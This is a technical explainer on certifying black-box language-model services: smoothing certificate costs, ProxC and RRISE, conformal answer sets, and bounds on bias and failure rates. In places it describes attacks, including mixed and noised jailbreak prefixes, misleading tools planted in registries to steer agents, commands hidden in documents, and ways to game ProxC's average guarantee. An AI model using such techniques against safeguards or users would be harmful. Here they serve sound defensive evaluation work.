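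Heavier noise would raise this limit. At a rate of 0.5, the masking ceiling for five repetitions of the passport request would be nine tokens, equal to the ceiling from meaning. A defender could set the rate by the length of the request, as AdaptDel does, but the detector would have to recognise the request with half its tokens missing. On single AdvBench requests, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cut Llama 3's average masking radius from 1.82 to 0.94. Long requests from real users seldom state their key words five times, as the passport example does.

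## Replacing thousands of queries with a cheap test that is right on average

A certificate based on votes needs many queries because it estimates the true vote share from a sample. At 99% confidence, the lower bound from a unanimous vote is 0.955 after 100 queries and 0.995 after 1,000. At a deletion rate of 0.9 with two labels, those bounds give radii of five and six words, and six is the largest radius this rate allows. Split votes need more queries. If the model labels 80% of the copies "urgent", the radius is two after 1,000 queries and three after 5,000.

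### What one certificate costs

Suppose the sorting firm certifies a 200-word message by deleting 90% of its words at random. Each query contains about 20 words of the message (roughly 30 tokens) and perhaps 100 tokens of instructions, and the reply is a label of about five tokens. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna both cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 and the most capable model in OpenAI's *Compare models* both cost $8 and $40.

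Providers also limit how fast a customer can send queries. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI allows 5,000 requests a minute on its lowest paid tier and 15,000 on its highest. The table applies those two limits and excludes the model's response time.

| Queries | Cost, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Cost, Claude Fable 5.2 | Time at 5,000 a minute | Time at 15,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.016 | $1.24 | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
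| 5,000 | $0.078 | $6.20 | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | $15.50 | $1,240 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 67 minutes |

Labeling the whole message once with Haiku costs about $0.00004, and a certificate from 5,000 queries costs about 2,000 times as much. If the model used 200 tokens of reasoning per reply, the $6.20 certificate would cost about $46.

For 5,000 such messages a day, the firm would pay about $390 a day with Haiku or $31,000 with Fable. It would also fall further behind every day, since a limit of 15,000 queries a minute allows only 21.6 million of the 25 million daily queries it needs.

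### A limit on the average error

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) propose ProxC (short for proxy certificate), which runs the full certificate on only a few hundred sample messages and uses the results to tune a test that needs far fewer queries. The test has a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over many inputs but may fail on any one of them, whereas a smoothing certificate gives a pointwise guarantee, which applies to one particular input.

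The tuning uses conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2022. Before the test goes into use, the method sets a threshold using a calibration set, a sample of inputs held back for this purpose. The calibration messages and the next ordinary message must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Independent draws from the same stream of mail meet this condition.

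Suppose the firm has 19 calibration messages and will tolerate an error on 20% of messages. Together with the next message, that makes 20. If a threshold causes at most four errors among the 20, the next message has at most a 4 in 20 chance of being one of them, because it is equally likely to be any of the 20. The firm doesn't know yet how the next message will turn out, so it counts that message as an error in advance and allows only three errors among the 19. In general, with n calibration messages, k errors and a limit α, the rule is

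(1 + k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

### How ProxC sets its threshold

An error here is a false approval, where the cheap test approves a message whose label an attack flips. A valid certificate rules out such errors for every message it covers, so the firm can look for them without anyone labeling messages by hand. It runs the full certificate on all 19 calibration messages and looks for errors only among those that fail to get one. It treats each of these as if an attack could flip its label, which is cautious, since some are safe.

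The test makes one randomly shortened copy of the message and scores it by how strongly the model favors the label. Suppose six of the 19 messages have no full certificate, and their shortened copies score 0.97, 0.91, 0.88, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.55. The firm is allowed to approve three of these, so it sets the threshold at 0.74 and approves any message that scores higher.

In use, the firm takes the label from a vote over 50 copies and sends one more copy for the approval decision, making 51 queries in all. A variant, ProxC-A, takes both the label and the approval decision from a single query, but the label can then vary from one query to the next.

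Zargarbashi and colleagues use the model's numerical score for each label, but many black-box services return only the label. The sorting firm could use GPT-6 Luna's token probabilities, or ask a model to state its confidence as a number. The guarantee would hold with either score, but if the score is only weakly related to robustness, the threshold will reject most messages.

### Allowing for attacked messages

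A message altered by an attacker is no longer exchangeable with the calibration messages, so the rule above doesn't cover it. ProxC extends the guarantee by using the randomness of the shortened copy. Suppose the attacker has removed three words. At a deletion rate of 0.9, a copy of the original loses the same three words with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and is then indistinguishable from a copy of the altered message. The original's chance of approval is therefore at least 0.729 times the altered message's.

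If the firm keeps the error rate on ordinary messages below 0.729 × 20%, or 14.6%, the rate on altered messages stays below 20%. With 19 calibration messages, the stricter limit allows one error instead of three, and the threshold rises from 0.74 to 0.91. The proof holds only if the random copy is new each time, so that the attacker can't prepare for it.

For images, where the noise is Gaussian, the limit falls nonlinearly as the radius grows. With the settings in the main experiments, a limit of 5% becomes 2.7% at a radius of 0.14, 1.6% at 0.25 and 0.41% at 0.5. The last figure requires at least 244 calibration images, because the rule adds 1 to the error count even if no calibration image causes an error.

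Zargarbashi and colleagues tested ProxC on 2,048 ImageNet photographs with a standard network, ResNet-50, and a limit of 5%.

| Radius | Certified in full, 2,000 calls | Approved by ProxC, 51 calls | Approved without a full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | none |

At the smallest radius in the table, ProxC keeps four fifths of the full certificate's coverage with about a fortieth of the calls. At a radius of 0.75, it approves nothing. More calibration helps at large radii. With a different image model and 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, a version called ProxC-H approved 38.9% of photographs at 0.75, compared with 59.8% for the full certificate.

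They also attacked CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a method designed to break smoothing. The average false approval rate stayed below 2% for ProxC and below 5% for ProxC-A.

### The text experiment

For text, Zargarbashi and colleagues used CERT-ED's edit-distance certificate with a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on shortened AG News stories. The test set had 7,600 stories on four topics. The middle columns give the share of stories approved, followed by the share both approved and correctly labeled. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how many of ProxC's approvals were for stories that the full certificate had refused.

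| Radius in words | Full certificate | ProxC | Approved without a full certificate, share of all stories | The same, share of ProxC's approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5%, 91.0% | 100.0%, 92.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 89.3%, 84.7% | 70.7%, 66.3% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 77.9%, 75.2% | 45.2%, 43.6% | 4.1% | 9% |
| 3 | 61.8%, 60.3% | 23.9%, 23.5% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 4 | 38.8%, 38.2% | 10.3%, 10.3% | 3.7% | 36% |
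| 5 | 14.6%, 14.5% | 4.5%, 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% |

Coverage falls much faster than it did for images. The last column is more worrying for a user, because the 5% limit is a share of all stories, not of approved ones. At a radius of five, ProxC approves so few stories that nearly three quarters of its approvals can lack a full certificate without exceeding the limit. Some of those stories may still be robust despite lacking a full certificate.

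The paper presents these figures as a guarantee against inserted words, but its correction multiplies the limit by the deletion rate once for each changed word, which is valid only for words an attacker removes. Suppose the cheap test would never approve a certain message, and the attacker adds the word "thanks". At a deletion rate of 0.9, one copy in ten keeps the new word, and the model might be very confident about every such copy. The chance of approval could then rise from zero to 10%, but under the paper's formula it stays at zero. The bounds for insertion and deletion seem to be swapped in the appendix.

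The figures are still valid for an attacker who removes words. The worst case for added words can be calculated from the table. The errors for radii of one to three closely match a 5% limit corrected at a deletion rate of 0.9, so that was probably the rate used. At that rate, an attacker could get up to 10% of the uncertified stories newly approved by adding one word, 27% by adding three and 41% by adding five. Over all stories, false approvals could reach about 5%, 13% and 37%, respectively.

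ProxC-H could be adapted to insertions because it applies the correction to each uncertified message separately. With the right formula, it could in principle meet a 5% limit on this dataset for one or two added words, but not for three.

Replacing words causes the same problem, since one replacement can also add ten percentage points to a message's chance of approval. If the correction ignores which messages already have a full certificate, that increase alone exceeds the 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that they could effectively certify only insertions, which looked easier because of the swapped formula.

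### Predicting the radius with a second model

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) replace the votes with a prediction. They collect 10,000 votes for every training image, then train a second model to predict the vote shares from the unaltered image. One call to this model gives the winning label and its estimated vote share.

Park and colleagues correct the estimate with a calibration set. For each image in the set, they measure how far the prediction exceeds a lower bound computed from real votes. With 99 calibration images and a 5% allowance for error in this step, they would sort the differences and take the 95th smallest. If that difference is 0.04, they would lower a new image's predicted share from 0.93 to 0.89 and convert it to a radius with the usual formula. ProxC, by contrast, only approves or rejects a message at a radius chosen beforehand.

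Across four image collections, the percentage of images that RRISE labeled correctly and certified at some positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the result from 10,000 votes. On CIFAR-10, it was 70.26% with RRISE and 70.88% with 10,000 votes. The comparison used a failure level of 25%, so up to a quarter of the corrected shares could be too high.

Training also takes many queries. Collecting the votes for one training image takes as many queries as certifying one input by voting, so RRISE saves queries overall only after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, roughly the number of training images. For 50,000 messages of the kind priced above, the votes alone would take 500 million queries and cost about $7,750 with Haiku. Running ProxC's full certificate on 500 calibration messages takes a million queries, or $15.50.

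Park and colleagues build the second model from the original classifier's weights, which a customer of a closed service doesn't have. The firm could train a small open model on the votes instead. The calibration would remain valid, though a less accurate model would need a larger correction. Nobody has reported how well this works, since RRISE's experiments cover only images.

RRISE also doesn't solve the firm's main problem, which is that an attacker may have altered a message before it arrives. Its guarantee assumes that new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs, and the second model receives each input without added noise. An attacker can therefore search for an altered message whose vote share the model overestimates. ProxC's correction for attacked inputs addresses this case.

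### What an average can hide

A smoothing certificate limits the risk of error to 1% for each message, whereas ProxC's errors can all fall on the same kind of message. If 4% of the firm's mail is urgent, ProxC could accept a flipped label on every urgent message and still meet a 5% limit.

The errors on CIFAR-10 were uneven. At a radius of 0.12, about 6% of all approvals went to images without a full certificate, compared with 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships and horses. Approvals just above the threshold were also much less reliable than those with the highest scores. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each class, which would require more calibration data. A firm that receives few urgent messages could take months to collect enough of them.

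The limit also applies to the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets, and the firm has only one set. In repeated trials on CIFAR-10 with a 5% limit and unaltered images, the error rate averaged 5.0% with either 100 or 500 calibration images. Its standard deviation was 2.3 percentage points with 100 images and 0.9 with 500, so the error rate from a single calibration set can exceed the limit.

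The guarantee no longer holds when the firm starts receiving different kinds of messages. For example, a threshold set on summer messages is unreliable in the first cold week of winter, when many customers complain about heaters. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend recalibrating on a few recent messages, which need no labels. But those messages must be free of attacks, and the firm may not be able to tell whether they are. A new version of the model also needs a new threshold.

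Attackers can themselves change the mix of messages. The proof covers an attacker who alters every message within the radius, but it assumes the originals come from the usual stream. Someone who writes sales pitches also chooses the original, and can send many versions of whatever gets through. They can also resend one unchanged message, and each attempt gets a fresh random copy. If the message has a 5% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in 20 attempts is 64%.

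### Running the full test on rejected messages

ProxC also has a fallback mode that runs the full certificate on every input the quick test rejects. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, this raises the certified share from 56.11% to 72.35%. The full certificate alone reaches 70.06%, and the difference is the 2.29% of images that the quick test approved but the full certificate would not have certified. The overall guarantee is therefore still marginal, although each input certified by the full certificate has a pointwise guarantee.

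The fallback saves far fewer calls than the cheap test alone. It takes 829 calls per image on average, 2.4 times fewer than the full certificate's 2,000, while the cheap test takes 39 times fewer. At a radius of 0.5, where the cheap test rejects three quarters of the images, the fallback takes only 1.3 times fewer calls than the full certificate.

With the same budget of 2,000 calls, the AG News stories would use an average of about 620 calls each at a radius of one word, 1,530 at three and 1,910 at five. If the sorting firm's messages needed as many calls on average as the stories at a radius of one, certifying 5,000 messages a day with Haiku would cost about $48 in fallback mode, compared with $155 for the full certificate and $4 for the cheap test alone.

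These averages assume the usual mix of mail. Each message that fails the cheap test triggers another 1,950 queries, which cost about three cents with Haiku and $2.42 with Fable, so an attacker could run up the bill by sending messages designed to fail.

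## Answer sets that contain the correct answer at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees that the set contains the correct one for at least a chosen share of questions, such as 80%. Every guarantee so far concerns only whether a label is stable, and a stable label can be wrong. The usual version of conformal prediction needs the model's probability for each answer, which many providers withhold. *API Is Enough* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2024) replaces those probabilities with repeated sampling.

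Suppose the sorting firm also wants the model to name the part of the heater that has failed, so that the engineer can bring a spare. The engineer finds out the correct answer during the visit, so past visits give the firm labelled examples.

### From repeated answers to a cut-off

Su and colleagues put each question to the model 20 or 30 times. Estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point at 95% confidence could take 9,604 samples, but conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, so a rough count is enough. The score of an answer is

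-F + λ₁H - λ₂S,

and lower is better. F is the share of samples that gave this answer. H measures how spread out the samples are, from 0 if they all agree to 1 if they all differ. S is the similarity in meaning between this answer and the most frequent one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ come from a search on separate validation questions.

H and S help separate answers that have the same frequency. With ten samples, F can take only ten values above zero, so many answers tie, and the cut-off must include all the tied answers or none. On the TriviaQA dataset, at an 80% target, sets averaged nearly 6.5 answers with frequency alone and 4.27 with the full score.

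In the example below, the firm has ten past messages and takes ten samples for each, with λ₁ = 0.5 and no similarity term.

| Message | Times each part was named | Times the correct part was named | Spread H | Score of the correct part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 | -1.00 |
| 2 | 9, 1 | 9 | 0.14 | -0.83 |
| 3 | 8, 2 | 8 | 0.22 | -0.69 |
| 4 | 8, 1, 1 | 8 | 0.28 | -0.66 |
| 5 | 7, 3 | 7 | 0.27 | -0.57 |
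| 6 | 7, 2, 1 | 7 | 0.35 | -0.53 |
| 7 | 6, 4 | 6 | 0.29 | -0.45 |
| 8 | 5, 4, 1 | 4 | 0.41 | -0.20 |
| 9 | 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.39 | -0.11 |
| 10 | 6, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.41 | infinite |

With n labelled questions and a permitted error rate α, the cut-off is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 - α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. The firm has 10 labelled questions and permits an error rate of 20%, so the rank is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, and the cut-off is the ninth-lowest score, -0.11. As with ProxC's threshold, the proof relies on exchangeability, which here means that the score of the correct answer to a new message is equally likely to have any of the 11 ranks. The answer set therefore includes the correct answer with a probability of at least 9/11, or 82%.

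For a new message, the model names the thermostat five times, the gas valve four times and the pilot light once. Their scores are -0.30, -0.20 and 0.10. The thermostat and the gas valve pass, so the engineer brings both.

If the counts had been 3, 3, 2 and 2, the best score would have been about zero and the set would have been empty. A wider spread raises every score, so this rule returns fewer answers when the model is more uncertain.

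### Coverage and set size

The tests used 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, 5,000 from WebQuestions (questions that people typed into a search engine) and 16 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Su and colleagues ran four open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, treating them as closed, and left out proprietary models because of the cost. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the table shows coverage (the share of sets that contained the correct answer) followed by the average set size. Conformal Language Modeling is an earlier method that also uses token probabilities.

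| Dataset and target | Sampling only | Standard method with token probabilities | Conformal Language Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 80% | 80.1%, 2.19 | 80.3%, 2.25 | 80.2%, 2.29 |
| TriviaQA, 70% | 70.3%, 1.08 | 70.3%, 1.21 | 70.1%, 1.28 |
| WebQuestions, 65% | 65.1%, 5.33 | 65.1%, 4.61 | 65.3%, 4.54 |
| WebQuestions, 60% | 60.0%, 2.68 | 61.6%, 3.01 | 60.5%, 2.86 |
| WebQuestions, 50% | 50.3%, 1.06 | 50.2%, 1.39 | 50.1%, 1.27 |

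Sampling usually gave slightly smaller sets than token probabilities, but it did worse at some of the strictest targets. With WizardLM, another of the four models, it needed an average of 4.07 answers to reach 75% on TriviaQA, compared with 3.01 for Conformal Language Modeling. Its sets were the smallest, or tied for smallest, in 12 of the 16 multiple-choice subjects. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) likewise found that frequency-based uncertainty estimates generally outperformed those based on token probabilities. A customer therefore seems to lose little when a provider hides the probabilities, apart from paying for 20 or 30 queries per question.

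The proof assumes that the weights are fixed before calibration, but Su and colleagues compared up to 1,681 combinations of weights using cut-offs from the same calibration set. This slightly weakens the formal guarantee, though with thousands of calibration questions the effect is probably tiny, and the measured coverage shows no sign of it.

A small average set size can also be misleading. At a 55% target on TriviaQA, the average set held 0.66 answers, so at least a third of the sets were empty. An empty set always misses the correct answer, yet the paper's check of coverage at different set sizes excludes empty sets. The firm could treat an empty set as a signal to ask a person.

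*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses set size to save money. A small model answers if its set contains exactly one answer, and otherwise the question goes to a larger model. If each of two models has a 5% error rate, the system accepts a wrong single answer on at most 10% of questions. On 18 multiple-choice benchmarks with open models, this rule beat the best tuned confidence threshold in most comparisons. The rule needs a fixed list of possible answers, and the firm could supply a list of heater parts.

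### Answers the model never gives

In message 10 of the example, the model never named the correct part, so no cut-off could have put it in the set. If this happens on k of n calibration questions, the lowest error rate the rule can guarantee is (1 + k)/(n + 1). Here that is 2/11, or 18%, so the firm can't guarantee that its sets will contain the correct part 90% of the time.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) made this limit explicit in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*. Their formula omits the 1 in the numerator, which hardly matters with thousands of questions. They took 20 samples per question from five open models on six datasets. Coverage typically fell short when the target was stricter than the limit, and otherwise stayed close to the target or above it. Taking more samples lowered the limit, but by less with each extra sample.

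The limit can be severe for obscure facts. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) sampled 50 answers per question and aimed for 90% coverage. Qwen3-8B, an open model, reached 81% on TriviaQA but only 37% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Both figures equal the share of questions whose correct answer appeared among the samples. Using the 32-billion-parameter version raised that share from 61% to 66% across all six datasets. The leading closed models can answer far more questions, but the same limit applies whenever their samples don't include the correct answer.

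The firm could add a label that means "something else". *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) does this with CPQ, a method for any model that can be sampled. CPQ estimates the probability of an unseen answer from the number of answers that have appeared exactly once. If 20 samples include three such answers, the estimate is 3/20, or 15%. After t samples, the expected drop in this probability from one more query is 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice. With two such answers after 20 samples, the expected drop is about one percentage point. CPQ uses the expected drop to decide when to stop sampling.

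On GSM8K arithmetic problems with a 95% coverage target, CPQ included the extra label in 16% of its sets, compared with 70% for Conformal Language Modeling and 61% for a newer variant of it. All three methods used the same average number of queries. The label always counts as covering the correct answer, so a method could reach 100% coverage by returning only that label.

CPQ sometimes adds the label more often. When Azizi applied CPQ's calibration step to 29 combinations of model and dataset, it added the label to 85% of questions, but the correct answer was missing in only 38% of those cases. Azizi's own detector added the label to 46% of questions, and the correct answer was missing in 57% of those cases. Both methods exceeded the 90% target if the label counts as a success.

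### Filtering the claims in a longer answer

Two long replies to the same question rarely match, so counting matches works poorly. Mohri and Hashimoto proposed in 2024 to instead split a reply into separate claims and delete the doubtful ones.

Suppose a reply about a pilot light contains four claims with confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the third is false. The cut-off must be above 0.6 to remove that claim. This also removes the fourth claim, which is true. For each calibration reply, the firm finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim, and it applies the same rank rule as before to these cut-offs. If the firm chooses a 10% error rate, at least 90% of the filtered replies will contain no false claims, on average.

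The scores can come from a separate model that compares each claim with a reference text, so the method works with closed services. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters on biographies, mathematics problems and search questions. Small models trained to judge whether one text supports another scored claims as well as or better than large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

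The main weakness Chen and colleagues found is that a reply with every claim deleted counts as factual. At high target rates, the filters met the guarantee partly by returning empty or uninformative replies. The team therefore also measures how often any claims remain after filtering and whether they are enough to answer the question. Filtering cannot add a missing fact, so a reply that fails to mention a gas leak stays incomplete even if everything in it is true.

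### Labels and averages

Calibrating answer sets requires the correct answer to every calibration question, whereas ProxC could calibrate without labelled messages. With both methods, a small calibration set can leave the true rate a few percentage points off target.

The firm learns the correct part only when an engineer visits, so its labelled messages exclude those from customers who fixed the heater themselves. If the excluded messages are easier or harder than the rest, the stated rate doesn't apply to all incoming messages.

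How meaningful the guarantee is also depends on the rule for deciding when two answers match. Su and colleagues required the same words, ignoring articles, punctuation and capitalization, so "gas valve" and "valve for the gas" would count as different. Li and colleagues used a similarity score, and a stricter threshold raised the lowest achievable error rate.

Even with good labels, the rate is an average over questions. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, calibrated one claim filter on texts about inventions and landmarks together. The filter met the target overall, but its coverage was too high for inventions and too low for landmarks. A threshold that adapts to each prompt brought both close to the target. Their claim scores use token probabilities, so a customer without access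 to these would need another score.

### Attacked messages and new subjects

Attacks can lower coverage without visible warning. In multiple-choice tests in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026), misleading text in the model's context cut coverage from 90% to 74%. On a group of questions where the model was unsure, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. An alternative scoring rule resisted the attack only because its sets contained nearly all four options on every question.

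A defender who knows the attack can calibrate on attacked examples. Li (2026, *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*) did this for language models that detect network intrusions, and proved that it restores coverage if the defender can generate the same kind of attack. An attacker who could query the model's score and adapt still lowered coverage. Qian and Xing (2025, *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*) found that calibrating at one well-chosen attack strength can keep coverage near the target over a range of attack strengths at test time.

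A change of subject also breaks the guarantee, as it does for ProxC. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, which improved coverage on MMLU when the subjects changed. *SConU* (2025) instead tests whether a new question differs too much from the calibration set, so that the firm can withhold the guarantee for it. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) found across eight models that changing the temperature or compressing the model can lower coverage, as a model update can.

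### Adding a robustness certificate

Randomized smoothing can protect an answer set against every attack within a radius. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes the basic construction, in which a higher score means a better answer. For each possible answer, the defender computes the highest score that answer could have on any text within the radius of the received text, and includes the answer if that score reaches the cut-off. The original message is one of those texts, so if the correct answer would have passed on the original, it also passes on the attacked version.

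Suppose the firm runs the model on copies of the input with 90% of the words hidden and scores each part by the share of answers that name it, and calibration sets the cut-off at 0.30. By the masking bound, replacing d words can change any share by at most 1 - 0.9^d, so the firm lowers the cut-off by that amount.

| Words replaced | Largest change in an answer's share | Corrected cut-off |
|---|---|---|
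| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.344 | below zero |

At a radius of three words, the set admits almost any part that the model names more than occasionally. At four, it admits every possible answer, which makes it useless. The urgent label earlier had a radius of five because it started with 95% of the votes and needed only half. An answer set has to include correct answers that won only a minority of the votes, so an attacker can exclude them by removing fewer votes.

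The table also assumes that the firm knows the shares exactly, but estimating them closely would take thousands of queries, as a smoothing certificate does. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) avoids these queries by using a single randomly altered copy of each input, much as ProxC does. Its examples use Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, so the firm would need a version for masking or deletion.

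An attacker could also tamper with the calibration messages, which in the firm's case come from the public. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) certifies coverage when an attacker has changed up to k calibration inputs within a stated limit. The firm would have to choose k without knowing how many of its past messages came from an attacker.

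## Bounding how often a service fails across many prompts

Calibrating an answer set requires correct answers, but people can recognise some failures without them. Suppose the sorting firm also lets the model write a first reply to each customer. A reply might talk down to women or give tax advice, and either would be a failure regardless of what is wrong with the heater. The firm can bound how often replies talk down to women by sampling prompts and counting the failures, which requires only black-box access. To bound how often replies give tax advice for every prompt anyone could write, the firm needs the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, which the provider controls.

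### Three hundred prompts without a failure

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues developed the counting method for counterfactual bias in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025). A model shows this bias when changing only the group named in the prompt leads it to stereotype or demean people.

1. Define a family of prompts. Each member is a past complaint with a random opening sentence, in two versions, one signed "Mr Shaw" and the other "Mrs Shaw".
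2. Draw a member at random and send both versions to the model.
3. Have an automatic judge, often another model, compare the two replies and record a failure if it finds bias.
4. Repeat n times with fresh draws, and compute an upper bound on the failure rate from the count.

The last step uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, as smoothing does, but each draw is a new prompt instead of an altered copy of one message. If all n pairs pass, the formula for the 95% upper bound on the failure rate becomes

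p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 pairs, p is 0.0099. A good approximation is 3/n. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate for other counts.

| Pairs tested | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.26% |

The method is cheap. At the prices given earlier, 600 replies of 150 tokens each from Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about six cents, not counting the judge. A smoothing certificate for a single message costs about eight cents.

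In return, the firm gets only a marginal guarantee, like ProxC's. The guarantee covers the average over the family, but an attacker doesn't have to choose prompts at random.

### Nine models under three kinds of prefix

Chaudhary and colleagues built their prompt families by putting random text in front of fixed pairs of prompts. They took 250 unfinished sentences about professions from BOLD, a dataset for measuring bias, and asked the model to complete each one for a man and for a woman. In another 48 pairs, they asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype about black or white people.

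There were three kinds of prefix. The first was 100 random tokens. The second was a jailbreak, a text written to make a model ignore its safety training, mixed with instructions from another jailbreak and with about 1% of the tokens changed at random. The third was the jailbreak with noise added to the vectors that represent it inside the model, which is possible only with open models.

Each certificate used 50 draws at 95% confidence and took one or two minutes. The table gives the average lower and upper bounds on the share of unbiased pairs for the BOLD sentences. The second column gives the measured share when the original, unaltered jailbreak came first.

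| Model | Original jailbreak | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks | Noisy jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% | not possible |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% | not possible |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% | not possible |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% | not possible |
| Llama 2, 7B | 99.8% | 92–100% | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 99.7% | 93–100% | 91–100% | 93–100% |
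| Vicuna, 7B | 89.4% | 93–100% | 90–99% | 73–89% |
| Vicuna, 13B | 99.8% | 93–100% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| Mistral, 7B | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% | 30–52% |

GPT-4's results are the strongest evidence for sampling from a family of prompts. It passed 99.9% of the time with the original jailbreak, but its average upper bound with the mixed versions was 96%, so a test with one fixed jailbreak would have missed the problem.

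A model that never fails in 50 draws gets a two-sided interval of 93–100%, so even the best scores are consistent with a failure rate of 7%. High scores can also reflect refusals, which count as unbiased. GPT-4 scored 93–100% with mixed jailbreaks on the statements about race, partly because it often declined to answer.

### Images, tools and filters

The same counting works for any behaviour that a judge can mark as pass or fail. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applies it to families of prompts described in a small programming language. A programmer defines a graph whose nodes represent things such as a road barrier or heavy rain, and the program samples connected nodes and turns them into a prompt.

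The team used a driving simulator to render 200 street scenes and asked Qwen2-VL, an open model that reads images, whether a right turn was possible. The road was always clear, so the correct answer was always yes. The bounds on the share of correct answers were 78–88% in clear weather and 3–10% in heavy rain. The model's mistake was to advise against a turn the car could have made, and the reply the team prints cites poor visibility. The team calls this a critical safety risk. The bound is sound, but whether it measures danger depends on what the programmer counted as a failure.

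In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) studied agents, which are models that call outside tools such as a calendar or a database. Many agents find tools in public registries where anyone can publish one. Each trial had ten rounds. In each round, a generator added five misleading tools to a pool of 300, a search program shortlisted ten, and the model picked one. From the second round on, the generator based the new misleading tools on the model's last pick. Some of the misleading tools had labels such as "[official]" but did nothing.

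After 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the chance of a suitable pick in all ten rounds was about 20%. With no tools added, the four models tested had lower bounds of 69% to 75%, but the comparison is a little unfair because those bounds are for a single pick, which is easier than ten good picks in a row. The drop was still large after just one round with misleading tools, when the upper bound for Llama 3.1 was 50%, compared with 81% with none.

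This certificate bounds success from above, so it can show that an agent is unreliable but never that it is reliable.

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) use the bound to choose between sets of instructions for a guardrail, which is a general-purpose model told to block attacks and pass everything else. They search for instructions that pass as much harmless text as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen limit.

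Choosing the best of many candidates on the same test data would invalidate an ordinary bound, because a bad prompt might pass by luck. One of the two methods fixes 20 candidates in advance and divides the permitted error among them. If the firm divided its 5% allowance this way, a prompt that missed none of 300 attacks would get an upper bound of 2.0% instead of 1.0%. The other method, CRISP, rewrites prompts in response to test results, but releases only coarse results to limit how far the search can adapt to the test data.

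In one setting, GPT-5.4 mini served as a guardrail against commands hidden in documents, and the limit on missed attacks was 10%. With the prompt CRISP found, the guardrail missed 1% of attacks in a fresh test and passed 78% of harmless texts. In every setting where CRISP certified a prompt, the share of missed attacks in the fresh test stayed within the limit.

### The choice of prompt family

Each of these bounds applies only to the chosen family of prompts. With the same kind of jailbreak, GPT-4's bounds were 80–96% for prompts about professions and 93–100% for prompts about race. In the tool experiment, the upper bound was 37% when the generator ignored the model's earlier picks and 20% when it used them. A vendor could therefore get a good figure by choosing a family of mild prompts, and the certificate would still be valid.

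The firm can avoid this by drawing prompts from its own mail, and Chaudhary and colleagues advise practitioners to use prompts common in their own application. The bound then applies to future mail only if that mail resembles past mail. ProxC and answer sets rely on the same condition.

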